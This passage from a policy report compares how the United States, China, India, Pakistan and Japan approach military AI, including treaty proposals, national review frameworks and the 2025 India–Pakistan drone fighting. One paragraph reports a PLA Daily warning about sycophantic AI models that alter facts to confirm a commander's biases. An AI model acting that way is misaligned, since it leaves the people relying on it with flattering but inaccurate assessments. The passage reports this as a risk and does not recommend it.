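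Some members of Congress doubt that the Pentagon should revise its rules so quickly. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker testing could lead American weapons to kill American or allied troops, or civilians in a country that hosts US forces. That country might then close its bases or airspace. An adversary could therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. The danger is greatest where American strategy relies most on access to other countries' territory, as it does in Japan and the Philippines. Gallego also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on or crossing their soil.

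Congress has begun to write rules of its own. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to shape policy on future AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*), though many of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions aim to speed adoption. For the following year's bill, Senator Mark Kelly proposed that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association considered the Senate panel's rules far from certain to pass. If those rules do pass, a future defence secretary could not remove them with a memorandum.

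### Whether Washington is giving up its influence

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want the United States to win the military competition. In November 2025, Jacob Stokes, Paul Scharre and Josh Wallin of CNAS argued in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* that Washington was neglecting a contest over standards that it had been well placed to lead. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt mainly with private companies and largely left out rules for armed forces. They considered the earlier American policies mostly nonpartisan and thought Trump could have built on them.

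They wanted Washington to help allies such as Japan and South Korea build military AI that works with American systems, including by agreeing on common technical standards and testing methods. They said it should also use the political declaration to spread good practice, because an accident with any country's weapon could escalate a crisis or turn the public against military AI and slow its adoption. Finally, they wanted it to talk to China about shared dangers, beginning with human control over nuclear weapons.

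Events since then partly support the critics. The United States endorsed the Seoul text but did not sign the A Coruña text, which won far less support. American reluctance may have encouraged other governments to hold back, though they also had their own reasons. On China, however, Trump has moved towards what the critics wanted by agreeing to a dialogue and an incident channel. In early 2025, The Strategist warned that Beijing would take advantage of Washington's hostility to regulation, and urged Japan, India, Australia, South Korea and Singapore to work towards their own regional agreement.

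The administration's answer must be inferred from its general statements. The White House calls Biden's memorandum outdated and says it burdened the armed forces with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. It lists international AI diplomacy as one of the Action Plan's three pillars and says accountability through the chain of command is central to its policy. In this view, the United States leads by having the best systems and holding its own commanders responsible for them. Allies that want to fight alongside American forces will have to adopt compatible technology, and some American testing standards may spread with it.

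That could work with Japan or Australia, but it offers little influence over China, Russia or countries that buy their weapons elsewhere. The June memorandum calls for a State Department strategy on AI with allies and partners, but that strategy concerns the threat from foreign AI, and the memorandum does not mention promoting shared rules for military use.

Trump has sounded more open to limits since then. In early November 2026 he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He was speaking about AI in general. A guardrail that Washington designs for itself,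 or agrees with Beijing without a treaty, would be consistent with both statements.

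## China: human control in principle, a narrow ban and a central role for the United Nations

China wants international rules on military AI, written at the United Nations with every country present, an approach the United States resists. Since 2021 Chinese diplomats have called for human control over weapons and restraint by the major powers. They support a treaty banning some autonomous weapons once governments agree on definitions, but the ban they have described would cover very few weapons. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are preparing for wars in which AI does much of the planning and some of the fighting.

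### The case for restraint and universal rules

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks all countries, and major powers above all, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" with AI. The phrase is vague, but it has a serious application to nuclear weapons. China has far fewer of them than the United States and needs some to survive a first strike so that it can retaliate. AI that combined satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals could help American forces find Chinese submarines and mobile missile launchers. If those forces could destroy most of the missiles before launch and shoot down the rest, China could no longer deter an attack.

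Qi Haotian makes a version of this argument in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Qi warns that a weaker power that doubted its weapons would survive an attack could face a "use it or lose it" choice. American restraint would then protect Americans too, because a frightened rival is more likely to fire early.

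Beijing also wants people to keep control of weapons and answer for their use. In the 2021 paper it asked governments to train operators, set up ways to hold people accountable and avoid fielding technologies too early when a failure could be serious.

China prefers to make the rules at the UN because every government has a seat there, whereas the United States wrote its political declaration first and then invited others to join. Beijing rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" written by blocs of countries in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper its State Council Information Office published in November 2025. Smaller states have some reason to agree, because a rule that required elaborate testing, for example, would cost the least for countries that already have test ranges.

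A similar complaint helps explain why China did not sign the A Coruña text in February 2026. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, wrote that China found the phrase "responsible use" too vague and feared that the text would lock in the West's lead. Jin added that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop its own systems, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

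Beijing treats American export controls as part of the same problem. The white paper lists technology restrictions by "a handful of countries" among the threats to international security, because they cut supply chains and keep developing countries from peaceful uses of technology. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao describes how Washington has widened its definition of national security to justify such measures. In the Chinese view, a government that denies its rival advanced chips while building its own military AI is seeking the advantage it should give up.

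The United States replies that the same chips can train a medical model or a targeting system. At least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. China also restricts exports of goods with military uses and tightened those rules in December 2024. It objects to controls that a few countries impose without negotiating them with everyone else.

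### How the official position has changed

The 2021 position paper covered military AI as a whole, including research, data and operator training as well as weapons. It explicitly allowed for countries "developing advanced weapon systems" for legitimate defence, and did not call for disarmament. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concluded in *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible power.

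Two years later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which is mostly about civilian technology. Its one sentence on armed forces repeats the call for prudence. The initiative added support for UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and a demand that developing countries have equal rights to build and use the technology. With these additions, China was offering poorer states access to AI as well as rules for its safety.

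In April 2025 China answered a UN request for governments' views on military AI. Its submission, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), gathered the earlier principles under the slogan "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". It also proposed that governments test systems according to their level of risk, an idea the 2023 initiative had applied to AI in general.

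The white paper of November 2025 gave military AI its own section, next to space and cyberspace. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, sees this as a sign that China now wants to shape security rules in new fields, and notes that it criticises American behaviour more forcefully. In the white paper, China promises not to join an AI arms race, but says it will keep bringing AI into its forces in line with global military trends and its defence needs.

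Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official at the foreign ministry, repeated that position at A Coruña and also promised to "maintain policy transparency". Li told other governments to abandon their "obsession with absolute military advantage".

China's demand for human control has become less specific since 2021, when Beijing wanted to "ensure human suspension at any time", meaning that a person could always halt a weapon. The April 2025 submission, the white paper and the ministry's account of Li's remarks all call for human control but do not mention suspension. China may not have dropped the idea, but a government that wanted to hold Beijing to it would have to cite an older text.

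### A ban with five conditions

China's most precise statement on autonomous weapons is its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the treaty talks in Geneva. It divides these weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which governments should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics. According to a scholarly article quoted in *China’s position on autonomous weapons*, China used the same five in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. The 2022 paper therefore added a category of weapons to regulate but left the proposed ban about as narrow as before.

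Suppose a Chinese warship launches a loitering munition to circle over a strait for an hour and dive on any vessel whose radar matches an enemy destroyer's. Nobody approves the strike, but an operator on the ship can call the munition back.

| Criterion | What it means | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or another means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No; the operator can intervene |
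| Impossibility of termination | Once it has started, nobody can stop it | No; the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situation and target | No; it looks for one type of radar |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected | No; its software stays the same |

The munition meets one of the five criteria, and China proposes to ban only weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Without its radio link, it would also meet the second and third criteria. If the navy then reprogrammed it to attack every boat it found, it would meet four. Nobody could stop this weapon, and it would sink fishing boats along with warships, but the ban would not cover it because it does not learn.

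The laws of war already forbid such a weapon, so the fourth criterion ensures that the Chinese treaty would ban only weapons that are already illegal. A weapon that met all five criteria would also be useless to most commanders, since it might attack their own side and nobody could stop it. China could therefore sign its own treaty without giving up any weapon its forces are likely to want.

The Chinese paper argues for a narrow ban because a general one could weaken countries' legitimate defences, and because a reconnaissance drone may be highly autonomous without endangering anyone. Its model is the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which also covers only a particular kind of weapon. All the major powers might support a treaty that banned only the worst weapons, but several would probably not support a broader one. The paper also invites governments to write more specific tests for autonomy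 and evolution, so the criteria could become clearer in a negotiation.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must comply with the laws of war and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". The munition could qualify if its radio link works. Without the link, it would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and the paper does not explain what should happen to weapons in neither category.

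Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China's position is permissive. On his reading, any weapon that does not meet all five criteria can be autonomous as long as people have some "appropriate" involvement. They would usually have to supervise the weapon but not approve each attack. China also wants each country to choose its own safeguards for acceptable weapons. In practice, this is close to the American preference for national policy, although the two governments describe their positions very differently.

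China's diplomats also say they will negotiate a treaty only "when conditions are ripe", which Mako takes to mean after governments have agreed on definitions and scope. In a working paper for the Geneva convention, China (2025) called the convention "the most appropriate forum" and stressed consensus, a rule that allows China to block any definition it dislikes. The convention's open-ended mandate of November 2026 suits this position.

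### The army's plans for "intelligentized" war

Chinese strategists describe military change in stages. Since the 1990s the PLA has prepared for "informatized" war, in which networks connect sensors, commanders and weapons. It now expects "intelligentized" war (智能化战争), in which AI also interprets information, proposes plans and controls some weapons. *Science of Military Strategy*, a 2020 book from China's National Defense University, treats intelligentized war as the main form of future conflict, according to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025).

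The change affects commanders as much as weapons. An officer planning a blockade might now ask staff to compare three options overnight. In an intelligentized force, software would test many more against a simulated enemy and update the best one as ships moved. The PLA has a particular reason to want such tools because it has not fought a major war since 1979. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) says the PLA uses war games and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience.

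At the Communist Party's 2022 congress, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". In July 2026 Xi again called for more military use of AI and autonomous technology, InternetUA reports. In August the outlet described an article in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. A second article in the journal gave more emphasis to people and machines deciding together.

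Some Chinese writers expect armies to have little choice but to use autonomous weapons. A Chinese paper published by the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, predicted that fights between such weapons would become "commonplace" as the technology improved. It also held that armies would have to rely on them in cyberspace and electronic warfare, where events move too fast for people to respond.

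Yet the PLA also teaches its personnel about the limits of AI. An article in the navy's newspaper, translated as *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), explained them to sailors. The military's main newspaper, the PLA Daily, regularly insists that a human commander must make the final decision. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) found this claim in 45 of the newspaper's articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 between those years, so the number making the claim grew somewhat faster than the number mentioning AI.

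These articles are consistent with China's diplomacy on paper, but Zhu's real-time decisions are harder to reconcile with it. If a commander can switch the software off, Beijing could call the arrangement human control, even when nobody has time to judge each shot.

### Whether China means it

Sceptics think China's diplomacy is meant to slow its rivals while the PLA catches up. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Chinese military writings contradict Beijing's public appeals for restraint and reveal plans to use robot weapons extensively. Mako considers China's position comfortable because the ban it proposes would not cover many of the systems it is developing. China is also obliged to review the legality of new weapons, but discloses little about how it does so. Mako notes that other major powers are secretive too.

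The proposed ban would hardly slow the United States, because a weapon that met all five criteria would already fail the Pentagon's own rules. China's other demands would have more effect, because a promise not to seek absolute advantage would most constrain the country that is ahead, and an end to export controls would help China obtain the chips it lacks. Even if neither demand is met, the campaign can win Beijing support among developing countries while requiring it to give up little. Jin's remark that China needs room to develop its own systems fits this interpretation.

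Other evidence suggests that Chinese strategists do fear losing control. In June 2026 the PLA Daily warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases (Liu 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). For example, a commander who believes that Taiwan's defences are weak could ask such a model for an assessment and have that belief confirmed. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that Chinese experts were worried about untrustworthy systems, poor data and weak testing. Qi warns that a very fast battlefield could escape commanders' control or "seduce" them into escalation. These warnings are useful to the PLA whether or not foreigners read them, so they are harder to dismiss as propaganda.

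The Communist Party has a further reason to worry about weapons that act without orders, because they threaten its control of the PLA. The PLA is the Party's army, and political officers serve beside its commanders to keep it loyal. The white paper's call for human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" hints at this concern. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* reports that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, so researchers who built a virtual commander for war games confined it to a laboratory. The Eurasian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that it had supreme command in the games, but that the researchers' paper cited the rule that "The Party Commands the Gun".

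Lim's collection weakens this explanation, because its articles defend human command in terms of battlefield responsibility rather than Party control by well over 20 to 1. However, Lim cautions that professional language can serve a political purpose, and that an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to endorse, not necessarily what its officers privately believe.

Distrust of officers could also push the Party towards AI. By August 2026 Xi's purges had reduced the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, from seven members to two: Xi and an officer who had never commanded troops in the field. American researchers who studied thousands of PLA purchasing requests suggested that Chinese leaders may want decision-support software to make up for an officer corps they consider weak. Lim doubts this would work, because officers who fear punishment tend to report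 good news. If a brigade claims that all its launchers work when a third are broken, the software will plan an attack with launchers that cannot fire. Sensor-based systems, such as those that track submarines, would be less affected.

Both readings can be true, because a government may fear its own machines and still want to delay its rival's. Qi comes close to admitting this by writing that neither country is likely to make concessions and that both want to use AI to shift the balance in their own favour.

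China could answer some of the sceptics by declaring that a lethal autonomous weapon is unacceptable whenever nobody can stop it, even if it meets none of the other criteria. That would follow from Beijing's 2021 demand. It would also rule out munitions that keep searching for targets after an enemy has jammed their radio links. The PLA would probably want such munitions in a war over Taiwan.

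## India and Pakistan: national safeguards or a binding treaty

India and Pakistan both want people to control military AI, but disagree about how to ensure this. India relies on its own safeguards and considers a treaty premature. Pakistan, whose forces are much smaller, wants binding international rules.

### India's case for waiting

On 21 October 2026, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that India had developed "a domestic framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI in defence". She added that India had co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). India is willing to discuss military AI with every UN member, but it relies mainly on national policy to address the risks.

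India set out its position in a 2025 submission to the UN, *AI in the military domain and its implications*. It wants rules on how armed forces use AI, but not on "the technology and its constituent components". For example, a rule on use might require an officer to approve each drone strike, while a rule on components might restrict the sale of advanced chips, which a developing country also needs for its hospitals and farms. India also wants any rules to respect each country's jurisdiction and technical capacity.

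This concern has a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. India first tested one in 1974 and never joined, and for decades other countries restricted its access to nuclear and space technology. A treaty on military AI written while the United States and China lead could have a similar effect if it let those two countries keep what they had already built and made it harder for others to catch up. On 24 November 2026 India's ambassador to the UN, Harish Parvathaneni, complained to the Security Council of "technology denial", as Webindia123's *India stresses human oversight in AI use during conflicts* (2026) reports.

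India prefers to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in Geneva. In November 2025 it voted for the General Assembly's resolution on these weapons, after opposing the 2023 text and abstaining in 2024. Explaining its vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns but insisted that the Geneva experts should not prejudge whether their work would become a treaty. India values the CCW for balancing "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", and the CCW's consensus rule also gives it a veto.

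India's position on landmines shows what kind of treaty it can accept. It has not joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because it wants to keep them for defence until there is an effective and affordable alternative, and it points to the needs of countries with long borders. But it has joined the CCW's protocol on mines and has stopped producing undetectable mines as a result. A protocol on autonomous weapons that followed this model would regulate their design and use without banning most of them.

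India does support binding agreements on other subjects. At the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, India (2026) backed treaties to prevent an arms race in space and to end the production of material for nuclear bombs. It said voluntary measures in space "cannot substitute a legally binding instrument". In October 2026 it again offered to make its promise never to use nuclear weapons first part of a multilateral agreement, according to IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment* (2026). That promise is already part of India's doctrine, so such an agreement would mainly restrain other countries. A treaty on autonomous weapons, by contrast, could rule out systems that India may want but has not yet built.

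However, a government that waits will find it harder to give up a weapon once its army has bought it and trained soldiers to depend on it.

### Two nuclear-armed neighbours

India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, which are close military partners. China supplied about four-fifths of Pakistan's imported arms between 2020 and 2024. After the fighting of May 2025, a senior Indian general said that China had passed Pakistan live information about Indian deployments, a claim Pakistan denied. Indian planners therefore have to prepare for a war in which Chinese sensors and software help Pakistani forces.

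A deal with Pakistan alone is unattractive to India because limits on autonomous drones would also leave it with fewer to use against China in the Himalayas. China measures its forces against those of the United States, so it has little reason to accept regional limits that do not bind the United States. A global treaty would avoid this problem only if China joined it and India could tell whether China was complying.

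India's policy of strategic autonomy also favours this approach. India avoids military alliances and tries to keep its decisions independent of any one partner. Its forces use Russian air-defence missiles, French fighters and Israeli drones, so committing early to one power's rules or technology could mean losing access to another's. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) includes India among the "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technical ability to matter to both Washington and Beijing. Tran argues that such states delay their commitments and align selectively because an early choice could be hard to reverse. That would help explain why India takes part in so many discussions of military AI but signs few of the resulting texts.

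In February 2026, Lieutenant General Singhal told a summit in New Delhi that India's armed forces were making every effort to bring AI into decision support, surveillance and reconnaissance, according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*. Singhal also argued that India could lead the world in using AI responsibly in conflict.

### How India evaluates military AI

The framework India described at the UN is called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, or ETAI. India's most senior military officer, General Anil Chauhan, launched it on 17 October 2024 with Samir Kamat, who heads the government's weapons research agency, the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO). A DRDO laboratory, the Scientific Analysis Group, developed the framework.

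It has five principles. The table applies them to a hypothetical system of cameras and software that detects people crossing the Himalayan border and recommends where to send a patrol. The questions are illustrations, not official tests.

| Principle | A question an evaluator might ask |
|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Can it still tell soldiers from herders in snow or fog? |
| Safety and security | Could an enemy fool the cameras or corrupt the data that the software learned from? |
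| Transparency | Can the officer see why it raised an alarm? |
| Fairness | Does it wrongly flag one local community more often than another? |
| Privacy | Who can see the images of villagers who pass the cameras every day? |

The framework turns these principles into criteria for judging a system, and separate guidelines list measures developers should take at each stage of building it. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, describes the assessment as risk-based, so a system that recommends targets should presumably face stricter checks than one that orders spare parts. The guidance is for both developers and evaluators, and DRDO promised to play a key role in implementing it. The portal's account does not include the individual tests or pass marks, or specify who can stop a system that fails.

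Human control is not among the five principles. A drone that reliably attacked the right targets without human approval could, in theory, satisfy all of them, although the detailed criteria may require more. India promises human "judgement and oversight" in its diplomacy instead. At the Security Council in November 2026, Parvathaneni said that such oversight should take account of the weapon and the situation, which gives commanders about as much discretion as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

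India's progress on the framework is unclear. It launched the framework in 2024, told the UN in 2025 that it was still "developing" it, and has said since February 2026 that it "has developed" it. The government does not appear to have named any system that has passed or failed. The American rules are not much more transparent on this point, but the Pentagon has published which officials must approve an autonomous weapon and when.

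Some of the criticism comes from India's own defence community. In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for an air power think tank in New Delhi, Gowri (2025) concludes that India has institutions for governing military AI but no explicit, enforceable rules. The Defence Ministry has a council to set direction and a project agency to help the services adopt AI, but compliance depends on internal practice, and organisations that ignore the guidance face no penalty. Gowri also found that defence and intelligence organisations were building their AI separately, and that India was running freely available models on Western cloud services.

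India has begun to address the last two problems. In October 2026 the Indian company Sarvam agreed to develop AI for the army, navy and air force under their joint headquarters, on infrastructure that India controls. The work covers operations, training and decision support, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026). Shared software could make common testing easier, but it could also spread an undetected fault to all three services, which makes the lack of enforceable rules more serious.

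Gowri expects human oversight to loosen as the systems improve. People would first approve the software's decisions, then supervise them, and finally leave some operations to the software. This is a researcher's proposal, not Indian policy, but it shows how a country could follow such a framework and still end up with weapons that nobody supervises.

### Pakistan's case for binding rules

Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. It fears that AI will widen the gap between its forces and India's. In 2024, India spent more than eight times as much as Pakistan on its armed forces. Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, because it relies on them to deter a conventional attack by India's stronger forces.

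In a 2025 submission to the UN, Pakistan warned that AI-assisted surveillance could give a government "a false sense of confidence" that it could destroy its enemy's nuclear forces. If Indian software reported the locations of nearly all of Pakistan's mobile missile launchers, Indian leaders who believed the report could be tempted to strike, even if it was wrong. Pakistan, afraid of losing the launchers, might move them out of their bases, and the same software might classify this as preparation for an attack.

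India's no-first-use promise gives Pakistan only limited reassurance. Pakistani officials doubt that India would keep it in a war. Even if India did, it could attack Pakistan's nuclear launchers with accurate conventional missiles without breaking the promise. A Pakistani radar or communications link may serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so if India struck one to clear the way for its aircraft, Pakistan could mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

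Pakistan also argues that AI makes force easier to use. A government that expects a quick success with few losses may attack when it would otherwise have negotiated. Pakistan shares the common worry about AI's speed, and fears that officers may trust a recommendation because a computer made it. These dangers exist everywhere, but India and Pakistan are so close that they have less time than most rivals to correct a mistake. Lahore, a city of more than ten million people, is about 25 kilometres from the border.

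Pakistan favors a new CCW protocol banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the laws of war. Meeting either criterion would be enough for a weapon to be banned, so the protocol would probably cover a loitering munition that nobody could supervise or recall. China, Pakistan's closest military partner, has proposed a much narrower ban that would not cover most such weapons. In the First Committee in 2025, Pakistan said the protocol should contain regulations as well as prohibitions.

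Pakistan wants other UN bodies to deal with problems that a weapons ban would not cover. The Conference on Disarmament would negotiate measures on AI and nuclear weapons, including a commitment to human control over nuclear use and a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems. It would also develop limits on AI capabilities that could be used to launch a pre-emptive strike. The UN Disarmament Commission would write guidelines for confidence-building measures, and the General Assembly would receive regular reports on new military AI.

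The obvious objection to the plan is that the Conference on Disarmament has negotiated almost nothing for three decades. Pakistan is partly to blame. Since 2009 it has used the body's consensus rule to block talks on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear bombs, because the treaty would leave India with the larger stockpile. India wants that treaty, but the two countries' positions on military AI are nearly the reverse.

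Progress in Geneva has also been slow. *Will states be able to regulate autonomous weapons* (2026), from the Pakistani think tank CISS, treats 2026 as the deadline for completing a framework on these weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, but the open-ended outcome of the November review conference suits India better than Pakistan.

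### Pakistan's own military AI

Pakistan is also building the technology it wants to regulate. Its air force founded a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. Pakistan makes armed drones, has bought others from China and Turkey, and uses loitering munitions.

None of this clearly contradicts Pakistan's diplomacy. The proposed protocol would allow remotely piloted drones and software that sorts surveillance images, so Pakistan could accept the ban and keep most of the systems it is known to have. The limits it wants on AI for pre-emptive strikes would mainly constrain India, which has more satellites and more long-range conventional missiles.

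But Pakistan's programmes make its position harder to assess. Pakistan does not appear to have published a military counterpart to India's ETAI framework, or to have explained how much freedom its munitions have to choose a target. As the weaker country, it also has good reasons to want autonomous weapons, because cheap drones that keep working when their radio links are jammed could offset India's advantage in aircraft. If Pakistan's industry learned to mass-produce them, its generals might find a ban less attractive. A binding treaty would test whether the generals support the position their diplomats have taken. So would a public national policy, which Pakistan could adopt without waiting for India.

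### AI and drones in the fighting of May 2025

India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and Pakistan denied involvement. Both sides used drones over the next four days, and they had not previously used them against each other on this scale.

Pakistan has since presented the fighting as a warning about AI. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, cited "autonomous munitions" when describing the conflict at a UN debate that September, The Standard reports. Indian officials instead credited AI with helping to combine intelligence and coordinate air defence. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, and the public evidence supports only part of what they claimed.

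| Official claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Both governments: India used loitering munitions | Photographs of wreckage in Pakistan support this |
| Pakistan: its forces shot down at least 77 Israeli-made drones | The wreckage confirms some losses, but not the total |
| India: Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night | Videos and wreckage confirm drone attacks, but not the total |
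| India: an automated air-defence network stopped every incoming projectile | India's own military acknowledged damage at several air bases |
| Pakistan: autonomous munitions were used | Wreckage cannot show whether a person chose the target |

The last claim matters most for a treaty. One of the weapons that Pakistan identified was the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition. An operator can choose a target through its camera, or the munition can home in on the signals of an enemy radar. When it homes in on a radar, the munition itself may select the target, depending on how precisely the operator specified the radar beforehand. The debris would look the same either way. Only the operator's records or the software could show whether a person selected the target, and neither government has a reason to let the other inspect them.

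The fighting showed that India and Pakistan will use large numbers of drones against each other, but public evidence does not establish that either side let a machine select a target without human approval, or that AI changed the outcome. An air-defence network can also be highly automated without using machine learning.

The evidence on escalation is similarly mixed. Drone attacks let both governments keep fighting without risking pilots, and within days they were firing missiles at each other's air bases, which is consistent with Pakistan's argument about a lower threshold. But the missile strikes might have happened anyway, and the two sides agreed to stop fighting on 10 May. Without drones, they might also have lost more pilots and retaliated harder.

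### No known official talks

India and Pakistan do not appear to hold official bilateral talks on military AI, and neither do India and China. Confidential contacts may exist, but India's and Pakistan's main UN statements on the subject mention none. Their diplomats meet in UN forums, where they address all the governments present rather than negotiate arrangements for a particular border.

India and Pakistan are unlikely to start a new dialogue soon because their relations are so poor. In October 2026 India used its right of reply in the First Committee to accuse Pakistan of treating nuclear weapons as "routine instruments of statecraft", according to The New Indian Express' *India slams Pakistan at UN* (2026). Pakistan promotes regional arms control through the General Assembly every year. India has long objected that its security does not depend on South Asia alone, an indirect reference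 to China.

India and Pakistan could start more modestly by building on their older agreements. Since 1991 each has promised to keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from the other's airspace, and since 2005 each has warned the other before testing a ballistic missile. Neither agreement mentions drones, and the second does not cover cruise missiles, such as the one India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. The two governments could also agree to warn each other before testing autonomous aircraft near the border, without revealing how the software works.

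India and Pakistan also hold similar positions on nuclear weapons. India said in February 2026 that humans would take any decision to use them, and Pakistan supports human control over that decision. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) describes the Indian statement as echoing the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command. A joint promise to leave the final decision to humans would not require either country to change its policy, but unlike the resolution, it would not cover the systems that inform the decision.

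The known discussion of military AI between India and China is unofficial. Sujan Chinoy, who heads an Indian defence think tank, called for global norms at a forum in Beijing in September 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). The two armies have practical experience to discuss from December 2017, when an Indian drone lost contact with its controllers and crashed on the Chinese side of the disputed border. Indian border troops alerted their Chinese counterparts and asked for help finding it, while Beijing publicly accused India of violating its airspace.

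## Japan, South Korea, Australia and Southeast Asia: rules made by smaller powers

Most Indo-Pacific governments cannot beat the United States or China in a military AI race, but an accident between those two could easily involve them. Suppose an American surveillance drone flying from Okinawa misjudges the course of a Chinese helicopter and hits it. If China retaliated with missiles against the drone's base, they would land in Japan, even though the Japanese government had not ordered the flight.

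Smaller powers gain most from rules that are adopted early and include as many countries as possible. Giving up a weapon is easier before the army has bought it, and a rule that only Japan and the Philippines obeyed would protect neither of them from Chinese or American weapons. Wide membership also helps countries that import their military AI, because a navy can test foreign targeting software properly only if the seller's government lets the company explain how it works.

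Waiting for the United States and China to agree to a text may mean it comes too late, but going ahead without them, as happened with the A Coruña text in February 2026, leaves out the forces most likely to collide. America's allies have mostly chosen voluntary rules that the major powers might still accept, but the Philippines and New Zealand want a treaty. ASEAN as a group has so far settled for a short statement of principles.

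All these governments also want military AI. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 troops in 2025. According to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2026), Japan also struggles to recruit, and its forces cannot track all the Chinese, Russian and North Korean activity around it. The paper predicts that East Asian forces will compete more on how fast they can observe, decide and act than on the range or accuracy of their weapons, which could make fighting easier to start. If so, the governments calling for restraint are also adding to that risk by pursuing military AI.

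### How Japan sorts and reviews its projects

Japan's defence ministry issued a guideline for AI in military equipment on 6 June 2025. When he announced it, Defence Minister Gen Nakatani said Japan needed AI to adapt to new ways of fighting and a rapidly falling population (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025).

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) sets out how officials review AI projects. They first ask whether the AI's output can affect any function that destroys things. If it cannot, the project is low-risk. If it can, reviewers with legal expertise examine the project while it is still a concept, and the ministry cancels it if it fails. A project that passes is classed as high-risk, and its prototype must also go through a technical review. The projects in the table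 are hypothetical.

| Project | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Software that predicts when a destroyer's engine will need repair | Low-risk; no legal or technical review under the guideline |
| A crewless boat whose AI identifies targets for an officer to approve | Legal and policy review, then technical review as a high-risk system |
| A missile that would hunt and kill with no human involvement at all | Legal and policy review, then cancellation |

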